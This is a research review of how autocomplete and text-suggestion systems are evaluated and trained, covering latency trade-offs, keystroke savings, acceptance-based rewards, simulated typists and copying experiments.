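Smart Compose had to respond to at least 90% of requests within 60 milliseconds. Measured in units of the time LSTM-2-1024 needed to generate one word, the average time for that model was 3.9 for suggestions of up to five words and 12.5 for those of 11 to 15. The largest Transformer averaged 25.5 and 69.8. It took longer to generate each word, and later words took longer still because it had more earlier words to process. Averaged over all suggestions, it took four times as long as the small LSTM.

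Chen and colleagues therefore kept the simple design that averages the context, and accepted the weaker predictions of an LSTM. The decision was easier because the models differed little on exact match, which they considered more important to the product than log perplexity. Even the simpler design needed specialised chips, which cut the 90th-percentile latency to a tenth of that on an ordinary processor.

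Developers still face this trade-off, because models have grown as hardware has improved. In the tests by Mishra and colleagues, small models took 60 to 90 milliseconds per suggestion when not given the earlier conversation, while Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, took over two seconds. They ran the tests on a single graphics processor with little optimisation, so a commercial service could be faster.

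Goren and colleagues use a looser limit in their chatbot benchmark. They make suggestions only between words, where people paused for an average of 718 milliseconds in research they cite. Mistral-7B saved 23% of typing with a limit of 150 milliseconds, 38% with 300, and 44% with 600. Removing the limit added less than two percentage points. These savings assume a user who can pick from as many as 100 suggestions, so only the differences between them are informative. The best way to save time was to generate fewer tokens per suggestion and read less of the conversation, while still generating several alternatives. The best setting was three tokens per suggestion at the tightest limit and ten with no limit.

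### How much to learn from the user

Chen and colleagues also used old emails to decide how much weight, α, Smart Compose should give to the personal model in its blend:

blended probability = α × personal probability + (1 − α) × general probability

Suppose someone has typed "sm". The personal model gives "smartcompose" a probability of 0.6 and "small" 0.05, while the general model gives them 0.001 and 0.3. "Small" scores higher when α is 0.1, at 0.275 to 0.061, but "smartcompose" scores higher when α is 0.4, at 0.241 to 0.200.

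Chen and colleagues tested 11 values of α, the weight used to blend a general model with a personal one, on real users' mail while keeping coverage roughly constant. Exact match rose until α reached 0.4 and then fell. The general model alone didn't capture individual habits, and the personal model alone was worse at ordinary phrases. In live use, the blended model raised the click-through rate by about 6%.

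A match with the personal model is better evidence of what a writer wants than a match with other people's emails. But it is still evidence of habit, and Smart Compose may have partly shaped that habit. The writer's sent mail includes suggestions they accepted, and unless developers remove these, the personal model learns from them as though the writer had thought of them unprompted.

### Communication aids

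Simulated keystroke savings remain a standard measure for communication aids. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, Gaines and Vertanen (2025) tested whether large language models could help people who select one letter at a time, for example by eye movement. They simulated an on-screen keyboard that always offers five words. On average across five sets of test sentences, a model based on counts of short character sequences saved 59.7% of keystrokes, and the best large language model saved 65.2%.

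Keystroke savings closely followed likelihood here, unlike in Smart Compose. Perplexity per character fell from 2.54 to 2.11 between those two models. The systems' designs may explain the difference. When a model's predictions improve from very poor to merely uncertain, a keyboard that always shows five words can benefit because the right word may now be among them, while Gmail would still show nothing.

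Gaines and Vertanen illustrate the gain with a user who needs one second per key. An average sentence from their set of spoken-style messages would take this user 40 seconds without predictions, 16.0 with the older model and 13.1 with the best one. The 18% reduction in time between the two models is the reduction in keystrokes converted to seconds, and does not include the time spent reading five predicted words after every letter.

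The result also depends on whose text the test replays. Real messages from people who use communication aids are hard to obtain, so Gaines and Vertanen paid crowd workers to invent some. They also used presentations written by one man with ALS, whose sentences were two to three times as long. Further training on everyday conversation raised the savings on the other four sets by two to four percentage points but lowered them on his from 63.1% to 62.7%. This shows that a model can improve on average while getting slightly worse for someone it is meant to help, though with only one such user, it can't show how common the problem is.

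### Chat messages

In chat, Goren and colleagues found that models often generate a correct phrase but do not select it. The researchers ranked candidates by perplexity, much as Smart Compose does with its confidence score. The table gives their models' average savings on messages to a chatbot.

| Suggestions allowed | Top suggestion only | All candidates available |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 24.1% | 33.1% |
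| Any length | 23.4% | 41.3% |
| Rest of the message only | 12.3% | 16.5% |

With one suggestion at a time, allowing longer phrases was slightly worse than offering single words. With a perfect ranking that always chose the right candidate, longer phrases would be clearly better. Part of the apparent advantage of short suggestions may therefore come from poor ranking rather than from what people write. Even so, 60% to 70% of the accepted suggestions were single words.

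Mishra and colleagues shortened suggestions by stopping the model as soon as its confidence in the next token fell too low. For T5, a small language model, this reduced the average suggestion from 18.9 characters to 7.0 on everyday conversations not seen in training. Typing saved rose from 20.9% to 45.8%, while the match rate fell from 6.1% to 5.6%.

The match rate fell because Mishra and colleagues count a match only when a suggestion supplies the entire rest of the message. A correct next word usually fails that test but still saves typing. Their measure of savings favors short suggestions because it doesn't count the keystroke needed to accept one. In their example, the user writes "who am I?" by typing three of its nine characters and accepting two suggestions, which they count as a saving of 67%. Counting each acceptance as one keystroke reduces the saving to 44%. The benefit of stopping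 early is probably real, since short suggestions can follow one another, but it would be smaller under the usual formula.

Their results also show how strongly replay can reward repetition. One system simply looks up the most common past message that begins with the same characters. On technical support chats, it saved 74% of typing for text that it had seen before and 2% for text that it had not. Any replay score therefore depends on how much the test messages resemble the training messages. (This is also why Gaines and Vertanen kept their new test sentences off the web, where large language models might have trained on them.)

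In one prompt, Mishra and colleagues ask GPT-4 and two smaller models for suggestions "as generic to chat users as possible". The instruction is sensible for a model that has to match a stranger's text. It also makes explicit a bias toward generic text that other systems acquire from the way developers score them.

### Good suggestions that count as errors

If the original writer put "Happy to help", exact match treats "Glad to help" the same way as a suggestion that reverses the meaning.

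Mishra and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that users usually have a completion in mind and divide their attention between typing and watching for it. In their view, working out whether a different phrase means the same thing takes effort, so users will probably ignore anything that doesn't match. This is plausible for a fast typist in the middle of a sentence. It is less convincing for someone who has paused because they don't know how to continue, and who may benefit most from a suggestion.

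Mishra and colleagues also rated suggestions by meaning. On their five-point scale, a suggestion with the same meaning in different words scored 4. People rated 200 examples, and GPT-4o then rated the full set of everyday conversations. On text that the models had not seen in training, GPT-4o's ratings placed T5 first when it was also given the earlier conversation, and placed QueryBlazer, which predicts from counts of short sequences, fourth. But QueryBlazer saved the most typing, 32% compared with 23% for T5. Its suggestions averaged only four characters, so they could save typing without conveying much meaning.

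Ratings of this kind only partly solve the problem. GPT-4o's scores correlated at only 0.57 with those of the human raters, which is rather low for a replacement. The raters were also judging closeness to what someone else had written, and couldn't know whether that person would have accepted the alternative or even preferred it. Judged against the original text, a suggestion that reproduces a clumsy sentence does better than one that improves it.

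*It's Complicated* (2026), a paper on the design and evaluation of communication aids, proposes recording when users accept a prediction that is close enough and when they feel compelled to edit it. This would help separate harmless differences from important ones, but it requires real users.

### The perfect typist

The simulated typist makes no mistakes, notices every correct suggestion and never changes their mind. Cai and colleagues tested how much these assumptions matter for their system, in which users type the first letters of words and a language model expands them into sentences. They compared the keystroke savings of 19 people typing on phones with the savings a simulation predicted for the same sentences.

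When the sentences came from a script, the simulation predicted very well which ones would save the most keystrokes, with a correlation of 0.91. When people composed their own replies, the correlation fell to 0.64. In both cases, real savings were usually lower than predicted. For several of the unscripted replies, people used more keystrokes than typing the full sentence would have taken, although the simulation had predicted a saving. Cai and colleagues attribute this to errors and changes of mind. The simulation worked backwards from the finished sentence, so it left out everything the person had typed and then abandoned.

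The gap may be larger for ordinary keyboards. Cai and colleagues calculated that an ideal user of Google's phone keyboard would save 48% of keystrokes. Li and Feit report eye-tracking data in which real phone typists saved an average of 14%. These typists looked at the suggestions without picking one for 38% of words, and looked and picked one for only 18%. The 48% and 14% figures come from different texts and keyboards, so the comparison is rough, but a difference that large is unlikely to be an accident.

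The imaginary typist also rejects bad suggestions without effort. Mishra and colleagues say that their measure of savings implicitly penalises wrong suggestions because these save nothing, but showing no suggestion also saves nothing, so the measure does not penalise showing a wrong one.

### Text that cannot react

In a replay test, the old messages stay the same whatever the system suggests. *Router-Suggest* (Mishra, Budagam and colleagues, 2026) gives some indication of what happens when people can change their text in response. The researchers built a system for completing chat messages in conversations that include images, and tested several models both by replay and in 190 sessions with people. The models saved considerably more typing with people than in replay. The researchers had expected this, because users often adapt what they write to the suggestions. When users do this, the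 final message matches the suggestions partly because the suggestions influenced what they wrote.

The live figure may be higher because replay was too strict and counted as wrong some phrases that people were happy to use. Or it may be inflated by phrases that people would not otherwise have chosen and that fit their meaning less well. Users gave higher ratings to the models that saved them more typing, which supports the first explanation. But they were rating the quality of the completions, not whether the finished message said what they had wanted to say, and nobody recorded what they would have written without help.

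Collecting new test messages from people who already use autocomplete would not solve the problem because, as Goren and colleagues point out, such messages would favour systems similar to the one running at the time. If many Gmail users accept "seeing you" after "Look forward to", the phrase becomes more common in their emails, and a later model that suggests it scores higher.

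## Simulated writers and systems trained on acceptance

Replay tests score a system against text that people wrote without it. A developer can instead train a system to produce suggestions that people accept. This requires either records of how real writers responded to suggestions or a simulated writer that responds in their place.

### Predicting text and getting it accepted

*Counterfactual Language Model Adaptation for Suggesting Phrases* (Arnold, Chang and Kalai, 2017) argued that predicting what someone will write is a different task from suggesting something they will accept. "I love this place" is a likely way to begin a restaurant review, but a reviewer may prefer the much less likely "This was truly a wonderful experience" because they had not thought of it. In one example from the paper's phone interface, the writer preferred a phrase that was about 1,000 times less likely under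 the language model than the one next to it.

Arnold, Chang and Kalai call a system good if writers accept its suggestions, and they set its reward to the number of words accepted. Testing every new version on people would be slow, so they put one reference model in front of writers and reuse the records. Each record holds the text so far, the phrase shown, the number of words the writer accepted, and the probability with which the reference model chose that phrase. The reward of a new model is then estimated as:

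estimated reward = average of (words accepted × new model's probability of showing the phrase / reference model's probability of showing it)

Suppose the reference model showed a phrase with probability 0.02 and the writer accepted four words. A new model that shows the phrase with probability 0.10 would show it five times as often, so this record counts as 20 words. Over enough records, the average approaches what it would be if writers used the new model, even though nobody has used it.

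This works only if the reference model chooses partly at random, because a keyboard that always shows its top guess produces no evidence about the alternatives. Arnold, Chang and Kalai therefore drew phrases at random but favoured likely words, by squaring each word's probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Three words with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would then appear 78%, 20% and 2% of the time.

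The ratio in the formula can become very large. If the reference model gave a phrase a probability of 0.0001 and the new model gives it 0.05, the ratio is 500, and a single acceptance of a four-word phrase counts as 2,000 words. One such record could decide which model scores best. Clipping limits this effect by capping the ratio, here at 10, so the same record counts as 40 words. This makes the estimate conservative, but making a phrase more than 10 times as likely as it was under the reference model doesn't raise the new model's score any further. Six-word phrases reach that limit quickly, because making each word 1.5 times as likely makes the whole phrase about 11 times as likely.

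### The desirability model

To check their method, Arnold, Chang and Kalai simulated a writer whose choices depend on two things. One is p, the probability that the writer would have produced the phrase anyway. The other is D, the phrase's desirability, which is added to the logarithm of p. With one suggestion on the screen:

chance of acceptance = p × e^D / (p × e^D + 1 − p)

If D is zero, the writer accepts with probability p. This writer has decided exactly what to write and uses suggestions only to save effort. If p is 0.05 and D is 2, then p × e^D is 0.05 × 7.39 = 0.37, and the chance of acceptance is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.95), or 28%. Out of 100 writers, 28 accept the phrase, although only five would have written it.

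| Desirability | Accepted | Would have written it anyway | Share of acceptances that replace something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 13% | 5% | 60% |
| 2 | 28% | 5% | 82% |
| 3 | 51% | 5% | 90% |

Suppose the system could instead show a phrase of the same length that 25% of writers were about to type and that has no special appeal. Training for likelihood would select that phrase, and the 25 writers in 100 who accept it would save some typing without changing what they write. Training for acceptance would select the desirable phrase because 28 writers in 100 would accept it, and 23 of those 28 would end up with different text. That may be an improvement if they prefer the new phrase on reflection, but the reward is the same if they don't.

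In the simulation, Arnold, Chang and Kalai set D to 10 for every word of six or more letters. This is an extreme preference. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the simulated writer would accept a phrase with one long word about 69% of the time even if the phrase's probability were only one in 10,000. The method learned to suggest long words, and the clipped estimate consistently understated the actual gain. So the estimation procedure works when the writer's preference is known, but the researchers invented the preference in this test.

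### Seventy-four restaurant reviews

The data on real preferences came from 74 paid online workers, who each wrote a review of the restaurant chain Chipotle on a phone-style interface that showed three six-word suggestions at a time. Together they wrote 5,125 words and saw almost 30,000 suggestions, including those that appeared in the middle of a word. Some writers used very few suggestions, while others built nearly the whole review from them.

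Arnold, Chang and Kalai then trained a simple model that could adjust how closely it followed ordinary word frequencies, how much it favoured words of six or more letters, and how much it favoured each part of speech. Even a moderate bonus for long words changed the output considerably. The model began a review with "i didn't see a sign for" without the bonus and "another restaurant especially during sporting events" with it.

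The trained model had a higher estimated reward than the reference model on reviews not used in training. It also beat a version that adjusted only how strongly it favoured likely words. The fitted weights suggested that the writers preferred long words and pronouns and avoided punctuation.

This is evidence that training for acceptance need not favour short words. Every suggestion was six words long, so the experiment did not compare longer phrases with shorter ones. The writers may have accepted long words only because they save more typing per tap, so the result doesn't show that they found those words more expressive. The improvement is also an estimate from old records, and no new group of writers tried the trained model.

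Several participants said that the suggestions helped them phrase an idea or gave them ideas for what to write. Arnold, Chang and Kalai thought most of the reviews were grammatical and sensible, and took this as a sign that people had evaluated the suggestions before accepting them. That seems reasonable, but a sensible review of Chipotle can still differ from its writer's opinion of the restaurant.

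### Putting a price on interruption

Chitnis and colleagues start from the opposite kind of writer, their idealised user with a fixed target sentence, who can gain nothing but time. The reward measures that time, in units of how long it takes to write one character:

- accepted suggestion: (1 − α) × length − β
- ignored suggestion: −α × length − β
- no suggestion: 0

Here α is the penalty for reading each character and β is the fixed penalty for being distracted. Chitnis and colleagues assumed 521 milliseconds to write a character, 40 to read one and 60 for two eye movements, which gives α = 0.077 and β = 0.115. An accepted five-letter suggestion then scores 4.5 and an ignored one scores −0.5, so it is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above 10%. The writing time is long for a keyboard because it came from handwriting that a device reads from muscle signals. The formula also leaves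 out the time to press the key that accepts a suggestion.

Autocomplete systems usually decide whether to show a suggestion based only on its value at that moment. Chitnis and colleagues studied whether a system that also accounted for later steps would do better by waiting. In their simplest case, the user has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". A suggestion now has an even chance of being right and would save two letters if it is right. After one more letter, the word is certain, but only one letter is left to save.

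If the system waits, it earns (1 − α) − β. If it shows a word now, it has a 50% chance of earning 2(1 − α) − β. Otherwise it loses 2α + β, but can still show the right word after the next letter.

| Reading cost per letter (α) | Show now | Wait for one letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.077 | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Waiting is better when (k + 1)α + β is greater than 1, where k is the number of letters still to come. With the researchers' estimates of α and β, that requires at least 11 letters. For short words, waiting is better only if reading a letter takes nearly a third as long as writing one. Even then, the farsighted and shortsighted systems disagreed in at most about 2% of situations across the 500 most likely words in the researchers' language model.

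The simulations led to a similar result. Chitnis and colleagues trained several systems by reinforcement learning and compared them with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.3, using sentences of up to ten words from text messages and Reddit posts. The best system, which learned offline from a stored set of simulated sessions, earned an average of 9.37 per sentence. The threshold earned 9.27, and the difference is well within the margin of error. PPO, a method that learns by repeatedly interacting with the simulated user, saved the most characters but earned less reward because it also showed more wrong suggestions. A developer looking only at keystroke savings would have chosen it. (The comparison was somewhat unfair to PPO, which did not receive the language model's probabilities.)

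### What nine people lost by looking

To measure how much suggestions delay typing instead of assuming it, Chitnis and colleagues asked nine people who work with computers to copy 42 sentences on a keyboard, with and without suggestions. They compared the times in 3,968 cases where the same person had pressed the same key at the same point both ways. A suggestion that matched the sentence delayed the next key by about 9 milliseconds, and one that did not match delayed it by about 50. The delay did not grow with the length of the suggestion, and people did not become less likely to accept suggestions as they saw more of them.

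These delays are tiny compared with the time a correct suggestion saves. When Chitnis and colleagues included them in the reward and set α to zero, the best threshold also fell to zero, meaning the system should always show its top candidate, however unlikely.

With four letters left, a correct suggestion saves about 2,070 milliseconds and a wrong one wastes 50, so a suggestion is worth showing if its chance of being correct is above 2.4%. But this calculation combines delays measured on a keyboard with the slow writing time from the muscle-signal device. If someone takes 200 milliseconds per key and must also press a key to accept, the break-even chance is still only about 8%. Under those conditions, a suggestion with only one letter left would save nothing and should never appear.

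Chitnis and colleagues conclude that speed is the wrong goal. They argue that a system designed purely for speed would show suggestions all the time, which users don't want, so users must care about something else. They recommend designing for satisfaction and convenience instead.

The argument is weaker than it looks because the tiny delays were measured in copying tasks, where a person only has to check whether a word matches a given sentence. Someone composing an email has to decide whether the suggestion suits them, and may forget what they were about to write. If that takes longer, a system designed for speed would show fewer suggestions after all. The claim that users dislike constant suggestions is also doubtful, since people in experiments have preferred suggestions that are always visible.

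The failure of reinforcement learning to beat a threshold suggests that a threshold is already nearly good enough for a perfect typist, but it doesn't show that speed is the wrong goal. Chitnis and colleagues acknowledge that simulating a perfect typist is a limitation and call for more realistic simulated users.

They may still be right that speed is too narrow. But satisfaction would not fully replace it, because a person can be satisfied with an email that took no effort and says something slightly different from what they meant.

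### A typist who has to look

WSTypist, Li and Feit's simulation of typing on a phone keyboard, drops the assumption that the user notices every suggestion, as the idealised user does. Every 50 milliseconds, the simulated typist chooses where to look (the keys, the text or the suggestion list) and what to do with a finger (type the next letter, delete, pick a suggestion or do nothing). Moving the eyes takes 200 milliseconds. The typist has to look at the list to know whether it contains the right word, and takes longer to recognise rare words. It also makes spelling and typing errors and has only a rough sense of how much of the word is left to type.

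Reinforcement learning finds a strategy that suits these limits. The reward combines a term for accuracy, a deduction for time, and a bonus for picking a suggestion. Li and Feit justify the bonus by pointing out that some people like using suggestions even when it doesn't make them faster. The bonus is large, adding between 0.5 and 0.7, while a perfectly typed word earns at most 1 for accuracy.

Removing it changes the results considerably:

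| | Words picked from the list | Keystrokes saved | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real typists | 18% | 14% | 42.7 |
| Simulation with bonus | 19% | 15% | 38.4 |
| Simulation without bonus | 7% | 5% | 39.3 |

Without the bonus, the simulated typist picks nearly two-thirds fewer suggestions and becomes slightly faster. If real people resemble the version with the bonus, much of the acceptance rate reflects a liking for suggestions rather than time saved. This evidence is indirect, because Li and Feit chose the size of the bonus to make the simulation match human behaviour. They also point out that the typist without the bonus may have failed to discover how useful suggestions can be.

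Li and Feit then varied the accuracy of the suggestions, the chance that the right word appears before the typist has finished typing it. As accuracy rose from 20% to 80%, the simulated typists picked more suggestions and saved slightly more keystrokes. But they also looked at the list more often without finding their word, which increased sharply at 80%, and they typed more slowly. Li and Feit call this overreliance, and recommend an accuracy of 60% to 70% unless a developer can achieve well over 80%. With perfect suggestions, typing became clearly faster.

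So a developer could improve the suggestions from 70% to 80% accuracy, see both acceptances and keystroke savings go up, and make people slower. It would be worth testing this on real typists before anyone makes a keyboard less accurate on purpose, because the finding comes from four simulated typists, and a real person might learn when the list is worth checking. Overreliance here means looking at the list too often rather than accepting the wrong word.

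The test of favouring longer words gave a more straightforward result. Putting longer words first increased savings, as described earlier, and the simulated typists wrote 39.9 words per minute, compared with 36.3 when shorter words came first. This agrees with the preference for long words in the restaurant reviews, although the method was very different. It also strengthens the more mundane explanation of that preference, which is that long words take more effort to type. Vocabulary preferences can't explain the simulated result, because the simulation has none and the word to be typed is fixed.

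### Training on accepts and rejects

Most recent work on training suggestions with accept and reject signals concerns code. Jackson and colleagues, whose reward for the Cursor editor appears above, collect these signals from over 400 million requests a day. Their method needs responses to the current version of the model, so they repeatedly release a version to users, gather data and update the model, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. Arnold, Chang and Kalai had to limit how far a new model could depart from the one that produced their data. Frequent releases remove the need for a single large update, and many small updates could together change a model substantially.

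The signal is crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of this kind of training, in which the editor records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. Someone who never looked at the suggestion therefore counts the same as someone who read it and found it wrong.

Acceptance can still be predictable. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) presents a small neural network that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion before the editor displays it. The network was right 92% of the time on a dataset balanced between accepted and rejected suggestions, where guessing would be right half the time. Such a filter could spare programmers many useless interruptions. But Mozannar and colleagues found with their own predictor that using acceptance to decide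 what to display can lead to worse suggestions.

The closest example for prose is *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to continue articles, using simulated acceptance as the only reward. A language model judges each suggestion by comparing it with what the author wrote. It applies a series of tests, from basic correctness to style and meaning, and rejects the suggestion at the first failure. Training raised the acceptance rate from 1.5% to 8.3%. GPT-5.1, a much more capable model, reached 17.6% without this training.

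The judge is a weak substitute for a writer. When it used GPT-5.1, it agreed with human experts on 81.1% of 1,200 examples, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.154. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 78% agreement, presumably because both the experts and the judge gave one particular verdict to most examples. Goren and colleagues had abandoned a similar judge for chat messages. The experts were also comparing suggestions with someone else's text, not writing their own.

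Fang and colleagues did test suggestions on 30 people, using GPT-5.1 rather than the model they had trained.

| System | Acceptance rate | Editing time |
|---|---|---|
| Writer asks for help | not applicable | 46.4 minutes |
| Suggestions based on the current text | 18.6% | 32.9 minutes |
| Also uses earlier accepts and rejects | 21.6% | 31.1 minutes |
| Also adapts when and how to suggest | 27.9% | 31.3 minutes |

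The first two acceptance rates are close to the 17.6% and 19.6% from the simulation, so the judge may be better at estimating an overall rate than at deciding individual cases. Unprompted suggestions clearly saved time compared with suggestions that participants had to request. But the last step raised acceptance by over a quarter without saving any time. Participants rated the last two systems the most useful and least demanding, so they may have gained something other than time, but nobody checked whether their documents matched what they had intended to write.

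*HUOZIIME* (Shan, Xu and Che, 2026), by contrast, describes a Chinese phone keyboard trained without acceptance as a reward. Shan, Xu and Che built the keyboard around a small language model, which they trained on conversations, many of them synthetic, in three personal styles. They used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to store or look up facts about the user, rewarding correct decisions, correct formatting and speed. Only four people, all with backgrounds in language technology, tried the keyboard, so it is too early to say how well this works.

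### Stopping before the writer's decision

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a code assistant without accept or reject signals. They want it to complete predictable code and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They cut existing programs at random points and use a language model to calculate the cumulative probability of the text that follows each cut. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold.

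For prose, consider the earlier email example. After "Look", the model gave "forward" a probability of 0.9, "forward to" 0.72, "forward to seeing" 0.18 and "forward to seeing you" 0.09. With a threshold of 80%, close to the one in Ellis and colleagues' simulations, the assistant would learn to stop after "forward" and leave the rest to the writer. Their study with people used a threshold of about 6%, because participants in a pilot had tended to prefer it. At that threshold, the assistant would learn to supply the whole phrase, including "seeing", which is the kind of choice the method is supposed to leave to the writer.

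Even so, the 18 programmers in the study mostly preferred this assistant to an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained version, and its suggestions were about half as long. Programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained version's, and deleted fewer characters from each one they accepted. So an assistant can achieve a higher acceptance rate without being trained on acceptance.

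Ellis and colleagues also show why acceptance rate is not enough on its own. In simulations with another language model as the programmer, capping suggestions at ten tokens produced nearly the same acceptance rate as their method for two of the three assistants they tested, but it led to fewer correct programs. They could measure correctness because each programming problem came with tests that a solution had to pass. GitHub can also accept a completion automatically and check whether the program still runs, but there is no such test for an email.

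### What the simulated writer already knows

A simulation must specify in advance what the writer wants to say. Chitnis and colleagues specify a complete sentence, Li and Feit a single word, and Fang and colleagues the passage that the author actually wrote. In Chitnis and colleagues' simulation, the finished text always matches the target, so no suggestion can change what the user says. Li and Feit's WSTypist can finish with the wrong word, but the simulation treats this as a typing error. None of the three can detect a writer giving up one idea for another, because the simulated writers have no ideas.

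Chitnis and colleagues suggest letting the simulated writer accept a similar phrase, which would be more realistic. But someone would still have to decide which phrases are similar enough, as with rating replayed suggestions by meaning.

The desirability model allows the writer's words to change and can quantify how often this happens, but it cannot explain why. For example, two reviewers might accept "This was truly a wonderful experience". One had been looking for a stronger phrase and is delighted. The other thought the meal was fine and took the phrase because it was there. A desirability of 2 describes both equally well, and training on their acceptances would make the phrase more common for everyone.

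The same limitation affects advice about design. When Li and Feit moved the top suggestion from the list into the text, their simulated typists sped up from 38.4 to 42.3 words per minute, or 45.1 with a keyboard shortcut for accepting it, because they had to look back and forth less. But inline text can also interrupt writers' own ideas, as noted earlier, and according to *Reactive Writers* (2026) it can become the default way to continue. The paper recommends keeping inline suggestions for moments when the writer's direction is clear, and putting those that might change the topic or opinion off to the side. The side position would only slow down a simulated typist, which has a fixed word to enter.

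Fixed targets also hide a possible problem with systems that plan ahead. Such a system earns reward from later suggestions as well as the current one, so with a real writer it might learn to suggest openings that lead to predictable sentences, which are easier to complete. There is no direct evidence that any autocomplete system has done this. But the simulations of Chitnis and colleagues could not have detected it, because their simulated user finishes the same sentence whatever the system suggests.

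## Copying experiments: keystrokes saved and time lost

Most typing experiments with people also fix the target sentence in advance, and participants copy it as quickly and accurately as they can. Vertanen and Kristensson (2014) call this the established procedure for comparing text entry methods, typically with 6 to 20 people who try each method over several sessions.

Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020), in *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed*, explain why researchers avoid letting participants write what they like. With free writing, there is no reference text for counting errors, and participants can rush through by entering gibberish or short, easy words. Composing is also slow and varies a lot between people, which hides small differences between keyboards. Copying removes the time spent deciding what to say, so the remaining time is mostly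 typing.

The two standard measures are:

speed in words per minute = (characters − 1) / seconds × 60 / 5

error rate = fewest single-character changes needed to correct the text / length of the longer text

A "word" here is any five characters, and the first character doesn't count because the clock starts when the person types it. Someone who copies "Look forward to seeing you" in ten seconds has typed at 30 words per minute. If they typed "seeung", correcting it takes one change in 26 characters, an error rate of 3.8%. If they typed "meeting" instead of "seeing", correcting it takes two changes in 27 characters, or 7.4%. A good alternative word therefore gets about twice the error rate of a typo, which is reasonable in a copying task because the only right answer is the assigned sentence.

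### Fewer keystrokes but slower typing

Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, tested how often a phone keyboard should show suggestions. People copied text with suggestions always shown, never shown, or shown only above a probability threshold, much like Gmail's confidence threshold. When suggestions appeared more readily, people needed fewer keyboard actions and liked the keyboard more, but typed more slowly on average. A developer who looked only at keystroke savings or user preference would therefore always show suggestions, even though people typed fastest on average without them.

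Kristensson (2021) points out in *Do you use predictive text?* that the experiment had only 17 participants, all using the same type of device. Much larger studies with weaker designs have also found that suggestions are associated with slower typing.

In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019), 37,370 volunteers each copied 15 sentences on their own phones. Those who used word prediction tended to type more slowly, and those who used autocorrect tended to type faster. Kristensson, who worked on the study, gives average speeds of 33 words per minute with word prediction, 35 with no assistance and 43 with autocorrect.

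These volunteers chose their own settings, so slow typists may have been more likely to use suggestions. The software also inferred that someone had picked a suggestion whenever the text suddenly grew by several characters. In a check of this method, about 30% of the events it labelled as predictions were something else.

*Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* (2023) addresses the first problem by adjusting for each person's natural typing speed. Among 15,162 phone users, slower typists used suggestions more often, but using suggestions also slowed these people down. So the habits of slow typists probably explain only part of the association.

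### Two seconds per word?

Alharbi and colleagues looked at individual words. They recruited 170 people online and analysed data from 150, who each used their own Android phones to copy 30 short phrases from emails. A web page added a suggestion bar above each person's usual keyboard so the researchers could record what the bar showed and when.

The right word appeared in the suggestion bar 94% of the time, but people picked an average of only 0.66 words per six-word phrase, approximately. This saved 3.43 characters per phrase. After subtracting the taps needed to pick the words, the saving is about 9% of a typical 30-character phrase.

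Words picked from the bar took an average of 7.07 seconds, compared with 4.98 seconds for all words. Alharbi and colleagues conclude that using prediction takes about two seconds longer than typing the word. But the picked words averaged seven letters, while the average word in the phrase set has about four. If typing time rose in proportion to length, the picked words would have taken around eight seconds to type by hand, longer than they took with the bar.

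Both times also seem too long for participants who averaged 33 words per minute, which allows only 1.8 seconds for a five-character word. The times may include pauses that have little to do with typing. Phrases in which people used the bar were slower overall too, but participants decided when to use it, so the phrases and people in the two groups may have differed. The study's strongest evidence of lost time is that people took an average of 0.97 seconds to pick a word after their last keystroke.

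### When accurate suggestions help

In *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption*, Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021) tested whether better suggestions would solve the problem. They controlled the accuracy of the suggestions, which is possible only when the experimenter knows every word in advance. They defined accuracy as the share of keystrokes a perfect user could save. For example, "calm" and the space after it take five keystrokes. To make three of them avoidable, the software withheld the word until the person had typed "ca". It also blocked other suggestions that could have saved typing.

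Thirty-six people copied phrases while a bar showed three suggestions. The accuracy of the suggestions was fixed for each person at 10%, 50% or 90%. To vary how easy typing was, everyone used three devices: a computer with a physical keyboard, a tablet lying on a table, and a phone held in one hand and operated with the thumb.

| Device | Words per minute without suggestions | Words per minute with suggestions (all accuracy levels) | Keystrokes saved at 90% accuracy |
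|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 76.5 | 68.2 | 15% |
| Tablet | 35.0 | 32.6 | 55% |
| Phone | 29.9 | 30.8 | 62% |

These savings don't count the tap or keypress that accepts a suggestion, so the usual formula would give lower figures.

People largely ignored suggestions that were only moderately accurate. At both 10% and 50% accuracy, they saved about 15% of the keystrokes they could have saved, compared with about half at 90%. Within each accuracy level, faster typists saved fewer keystrokes, even though the same savings were available to them.

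Suggestions rarely made people type faster. On the computer, they never did, even at 90% accuracy. On the phone and tablet, they helped mainly slow typists, and typically only at 90% accuracy. Averaged over the three devices, people typed about 47 words per minute without suggestions, 38.2 when suggestions were 10% accurate, and 50.4 when they were 90% accurate. The 10% accurate suggestions therefore apparently slowed people by about nine words per minute, while the 90% accurate ones sped them up by about three. One very fast typist, who lost 79 words per minute on one device, accounts for roughly two of the nine. The test without suggestions was short and always came first, so these differences are approximate.

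Ordinary keyboards are more accurate than the levels at which people gained little, but less accurate than the level at which some gained speed. Roy and colleagues calculated that Apple's suggestion software could save a perfect user 69% of keystrokes on the same set of phrases if it offered three words, or 55% if it offered one. Some participants in the 90% group found their suggestions "unnaturally accurate".

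The result for computers may not carry over to Gmail. Participants pressed 1, 2 or 3 to pick words from a bar at the bottom of the screen, whereas Gmail shows a phrase at the cursor, where it is easier to see without looking away. Roy and colleagues say it is unclear whether inline suggestions would produce the same pattern.

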